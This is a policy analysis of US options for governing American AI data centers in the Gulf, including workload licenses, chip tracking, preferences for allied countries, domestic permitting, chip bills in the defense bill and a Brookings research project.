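One simple condition would limit Gulf sites to running models already on sale to the public. The operator would keep a list of the models on its machines, and American inspectors would audit the list. This would work better than a ban on training, because developers also use inference to build new models. Some training methods have a model generate millions of answers and then learn from the best ones, so the same chips may switch between training and inference all day.

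Monitoring is improving, but it mostly shows where chips are rather than what they are doing. On November 30, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies specializing in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits, Faisal reports. Humain and Core42 would presumably have to comply. Checking which model is running would still depend on the operator's records and honesty.

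This option is the most precise of the six but also the easiest to weaken quietly, because the conditions could be secret, the inspectors too few, or the exemptions too broad. The July rule's exemptions for American companies have no end date, so BIS would have to amend the rule to add workload conditions for them. BIS will have an easier opportunity to add conditions when G42's exemption expires on April 6, 2027.

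### Preference for close allies

Washington could make it easier to build AI data centers in countries with close military ties to the United States, reliable courts and a good record of protecting American secrets. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy suggested Australia, Canada, Finland and Norway. A developer that could not get power in Texas could then build in one of these countries without putting its most valuable models under an autocratic government.

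The administration has no consistent ranking of this kind. Its July rule put the UAE in the same favored group as South Korea, and its tax threat singled out Finland. Trump also said the United States would join a new AI program with Australia, India and Japan only "on a limited basis," according to Stan. "We're keeping it in this country," he said.

Even if US policy clearly favored allies, they might not have enough power ready. Alberta has limited new connections for large users through 2028, and none of these governments has offered to finance 5 GW for American tenants. Allies also have their own intelligence services and laws on access to data, so a policy favoring them should probably reduce security checks rather than remove them.

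### Faster power and permitting at home

The Senate passed a bipartisan bill on November 19 to speed up permits for power plants, transmission lines and other energy projects. According to *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (Daly and Cooper, 2026), the bill would also make data centers pay for the energy they use and for upgrades to the larger transmission network. Trump praised the bill, which went to the House. If the House does not pass it before the new Congress begins in January, senators will have to start again.

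Many supporters and critics of the Gulf projects would welcome faster construction in the United States. In the Carnegie model, cutting nine months from American projects would put the country ahead of the UAE. The Senate bill alone is unlikely to achieve that everywhere, because quicker reviews will not increase the supply of gas turbines or overturn a county's ban on data centers.

Trump has responded to local opposition by saying that communities should make developers pay them. He described one place, which he did not name, where residents receive $10,000 each. Such payments are economically plausible, since paying 50,000 people $10,000 each would cost a developer $500 million, less than the value of one month of computing at a gigawatt site. Residents who object to noise or water use might still refuse, and payments to a town would not help people elsewhere who worry about their electricity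 bills.

### Bills in Congress

In early December, three chip bills were close to being added to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. The House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed.

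| Bill | Main provisions | Likely effect on Gulf sites | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bars sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and restricts remote access | Less renting to Chinese customers | Agreed for the defense bill |
| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad | Closer monitoring | Agreed for the defense bill |
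| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment for China | Little direct effect | Agreed for the defense bill |
| Permitting bill | Speeds up energy projects and makes data centers pay for grid upgrades | Less need for foreign sites | Passed by the Senate, before the House |

Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the chip measures have a good chance of becoming law. They could still be dropped, as the GAIN AI Act was a year earlier. As described, none of them would cap American computing in the Gulf or limit the models companies run there.

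The AI Overwatch Act would also give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chip sales. If the final text covers the Gulf, lawmakers could use this power to block sales to Humain, which still needs licenses. They could not use it to block exempt shipments to OpenAI or G42, because those shipments would not need a license.

### The Brookings project

Brookings is developing a way to decide, case by case, which assets and workloads can go to which countries and under what conditions. Its August 2026 scoping paper defines the problem and sets out a research plan, and most of the findings are still to come. The researchers prepared the paper with feedback from two private roundtables.

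The paper describes four risks of foreign sites: theft or sabotage, the host country's legal powers, dependence on the host, and physical attack. It treats physical attack differently from political pressure because no agreement with the host country can guarantee a site's safety from a third country's missiles.

According to the paper, none of these risks rules out foreign hosting. Their severity depends on whether an American or a foreign company operates the site, what the site is used for, and how closely the host country's aims match those of the United States.

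Over nine months, the researchers plan to compare the risks across workloads and countries and estimate how likely and severe different threats are. They will examine host countries' laws and security, and who owns and controls each site. They also intend to identify when dependence would be unacceptable and to test which weaknesses technology, contracts or diplomacy could fix. The final papers will offer policy options to governments, developers and investors.

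Google.org, Google's charitable arm, is funding the project. Google has a direct interest in the project's conclusions because it builds data centers abroad, was negotiating for space on the Abu Dhabi campus in 2025, and may be the target of Trump's remark about Finland. Brookings discloses the funding and states that its publications represent only their authors' views. The scoping paper does not argue for Google's projects, but the later papers would show independence more clearly if they recommended limits that would cost Google money.

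The project's timing may reduce its influence. Nine months from August 3 is early May 2027, a month after G42's exemption expires, so the Commerce Department may settle the most important pending question about the campus before the researchers finish.

### Three cases

The effects of the six options depend on what a data center is used for. An American company might use a site in Abu Dhabi to serve Gulf customers with a model already on sale, to run overflow inference (requests from Americans that its sites at home lack the power to handle), or to train its next frontier model.

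| Option | Inference for Gulf customers | Overflow inference for Americans | Frontier training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | Raises the price of a local service | Could cancel the savings | Might not deter a company in a hurry |
| 7 percent cap | Usually leaves enough room | Limits dependence on the host | Blocks a 1 GW site unless the company has over 14 GW in total |
| Priority for American buyers | Delays chips that G42 buys | Keeps chips at home only if location counts | Keeps chips at home only if location counts |
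| Workload license | Allowed, with customer checks | Allowed for released models | Refused |
| Preference for allies | Little help, since the customers are in the Gulf | Moves work to Canada or the Nordic countries | Moves the run to an ally |
| Faster power at home | Little effect | Removes most of the need | Removes most of the need |

The case for allowing inference for Gulf customers is strong. A bank in Abu Dhabi may need fast answers or have to keep its records in the country, so Bragg's colleague Ina Fried is right that companies building at home often need foreign sites as well. A tax would make the American service more expensive and help a local competitor, perhaps one running a Chinese model, without bringing the work to Texas.

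Overflow inference is acceptable in small amounts because a company can bring the work home if it keeps copies of its models and enough spare computing elsewhere. A company that sent a fifth of its computing abroad would not have enough spare computing to do this, so a cap makes more sense here than in the other cases. Washington should also check that the company is short of power at home, not chips.

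The case for using Gulf data centers is weakest for frontier training runs. The company would put an unreleased model near another government's intelligence service and risk losing months of work in an attack, to save a few percent of the cost. A large gain in speed could strengthen the case, but a close ally might offer the same gain with less risk. Few companies seem to want to train frontier models in the Gulf, so a ban now would disrupt few plans. It would be harder to impose once someone had built a site for the purpose.

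### Where supporters and critics agree

Supporters such as Soliman and critics such as Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy could both accept a public security standard with real inspections, because it would give supporters predictable deliveries and critics evidence that the rules work.

Both sides could also accept Gulf data centers that run inference for local customers, particularly if an American company operates them and keeps Chinese customers out. These data centers would spread American technology in the region without the very large sites that critics oppose.

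The two sides still disagree about scale. Customers in the Middle East, Africa and South Asia will probably not need close to 5 GW from one campus soon. The rest of the capacity would have to go to overflow work or frontier development, and the two sides agree much less about those uses.
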